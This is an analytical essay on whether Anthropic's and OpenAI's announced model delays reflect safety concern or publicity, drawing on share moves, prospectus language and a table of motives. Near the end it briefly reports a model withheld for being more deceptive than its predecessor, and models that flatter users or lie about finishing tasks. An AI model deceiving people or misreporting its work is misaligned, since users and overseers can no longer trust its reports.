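Investors had another reason to be excited about Anthropic that Monday. Reuters reported that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and rumours had circulated all weekend. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1%. If the same news lifted Anthropic, investors were rewarding evidence that its models are powerful, which is the effect critics describe, but that evidence did not come from the delay.

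Nolan reported that the shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, after the essay had appeared. If investors had absorbed the news by then, the essay caused at most that part of the day's gain, or about $84 billion. It probably caused less, because the Friday rally and the encryption rumours would also have affected the opening price. Still, if the essay caused only about one percent of the day's gain, it would have been worth more to shareholders than the highest estimate of lost revenue.

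Investors may also have known about a delay already. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on the day of the listing, the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It is unclear whether this was the delay Amodei described. If it was, investors had the news eleven days before the essay, in a document that warned safety measures might slow the company down, and the shares then fell below their offer price.

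The order of events counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic staged the essay for investors. Ortutay reported that the company raised $81 billion in its share sale. If its executives had expected the essay to lift the price by 7%, they could have published it before the sale and raised perhaps $5.7 billion more. Because the essay came out after the sale, the gain went to people who already held shares. Some of them work at Anthropic, but employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since securities rules restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares.

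For comparison, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu studied American product recalls from 1996 to 2007 and found that companies lost more market value when they acted early than when they waited. The researchers suggested that investors took prompt action as a sign of serious losses to come. Investors in AI companies may read caution differently, because a dangerous model may also be very useful, whereas a hidden danger in a product such as a toaster only makes it worse.

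### What Anthropic told investors about danger

If danger sells shares, we would expect Anthropic to have emphasized it in its prospectus. The prospectus does mention it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also notes the risks to the business from Amodei's reputation.

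Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and got the opposite impression. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also inferred that Anthropic would not slow down unless its competitors did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company was unilaterally delaying a training run.

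Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the mention of extinction is weak evidence of anything. The muted tone is more informative, because it suggests that Anthropic's executives, or at least their lawyers, expected talk of catastrophe to worry investors more than it attracted them. This weakens the simplest version of the marketing charge, but it also lets critics make a stronger version, that the company describes the danger vividly in essays and mildly to prospective investors.

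### The Race to the Top

Amodei does not deny that Anthropic benefits from its reputation. In his November essay, he described a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then push its competitors to copy it. His main example is new hires who tell other employers why they chose Anthropic, and he says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

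In this account, a safety measure protects only against Anthropic's own models unless publicity spreads it to other developers. Amodei was just as open about the purpose of his policy proposals, which Anthropic backed with money. He called them "first steps to signal our seriousness".

The plan works only if the people who reward companies can tell a real practice from a good description of one. A job candidate who visits a company and talks to its engineers may be able to, but a customer or journalist usually cannot. If customers and journalists reward announcements, competitors will learn to make announcements. Amodei also says only that other companies become "much more interested" in a practice, not that they adopt it.

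His evidence on recruitment is his own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in being believed. His account is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and many worry about the technology. But Coxon's resignation shows that Anthropic can lose people over the same concerns, and Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A fair test would count how many candidates joined because of a delay and how many people stayed away or left because they thought it was too small. It would also compare Anthropic with a developer that had announced nothing.

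Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a safety argument for staying ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but a sceptic can answer that almost any commercial success would count as progress under it. His argument would be more convincing if he named a result that would persuade him the strategy had failed, such as two years in which competitors copied Anthropic's announcements but not its safeguards.

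### Who believes the announcements?

Audiences have reacted very differently to these announcements. Officials in Washington clearly believed that Mythos Preview was powerful, since they wrote an executive order in response. But they did not believe that Anthropic had made Fable 5 safe enough to sell, and they stopped it within days.

The people who know most about AI safety were among the least impressed. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, according to Nolan, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Coxon spoke to them. The November delay came eleven days later and may have changed some minds, but most of these critics objected to what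 Anthropic was building, and a six-week wait would not have satisfied them.

Business customers seem to care about safety for more practical reasons. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes described misbehaving AI as an operational risk that grows as companies give AI agents more access to their systems. Rolfes called safety "central" to Anthropic's brand and thought a failure could damage business customers' trust. Critics tend to overlook that advertising its caution also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to be cautious, because a company known for safety loses more from an accident than one that never mentioned it.

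Experiments in other fields suggest how the general public might respond. Many people in Quek's experiments believed a threat even though the sender had given up nothing to make it. In 2006 the marketing researchers Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz reported that charitable work improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when they were unsure, and hurt the image when they suspected a selfish motive. The work also helped the company's image more when the company spent more on the cause than on advertising it. If the same is true of AI, a short delay announced in a long essay could hurt a company's image more than a long delay announced briefly. But the participants were judging invented threats and familiar consumer companies, and people deciding whether to trust an AI model with their work may think differently.

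### Motives and effects

Whether a delay sells a product is separate from whether it makes anyone safer. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview purely for attention, Mozilla would still have repaired the flaws the model found in Firefox. A developer that sincerely fears its own model can still help the model sell, or alarm a competitor into working faster.

A company's motive for delaying a release helps predict what it will do next. A developer that delays for the good publicity will stop when the publicity turns bad or when everyone has grown used to delays. Some conduct is easier to explain by a desire for publicity than by concern for safety, or vice versa.

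| What a developer does | Motive that explains it better | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet about a delay while it lasts | Safety | Anthropic with the first Claude in 2022 |
| Gives a reason that makes the product look worse | Safety | OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it called more deceptive than its predecessor |
| Announces a halt at once and its end much later | Publicity | OpenAI, which took 22 days to disclose that training had resumed in October |
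| Announces a danger shortly before raising money | Publicity | Anthropic with Mythos Preview, seven weeks before a funding round, though it published the November essay after its share sale |
| Describes the danger differently to the public and to investors | Publicity | Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right about its prospectus |
| Shortens a delay when a rival launches | Commercial pressure | The Straits Times reported that Anthropic considered a launch to counter GPT-6 Astra, but not that it cut short any delay |

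No single row is strong evidence, and both companies appear on both sides. A developer that knew outsiders were using such a list could also imitate the more flattering entries, for example by not announcing a delay and arranging for someone to discover it.

The kinds of danger that lead a company to delay its models are harder to fake over several years. A company that mainly wants attention has good reason to delay a model over hacking or biological risks, but little reason to announce that a model flatters its users, gives bad medical advice or lies about whether it finished a task. Both companies have held back models over hacking. GPT-6.1 Astra is so far the only prominent model that a developer withheld mainly because it was untrustworthy.
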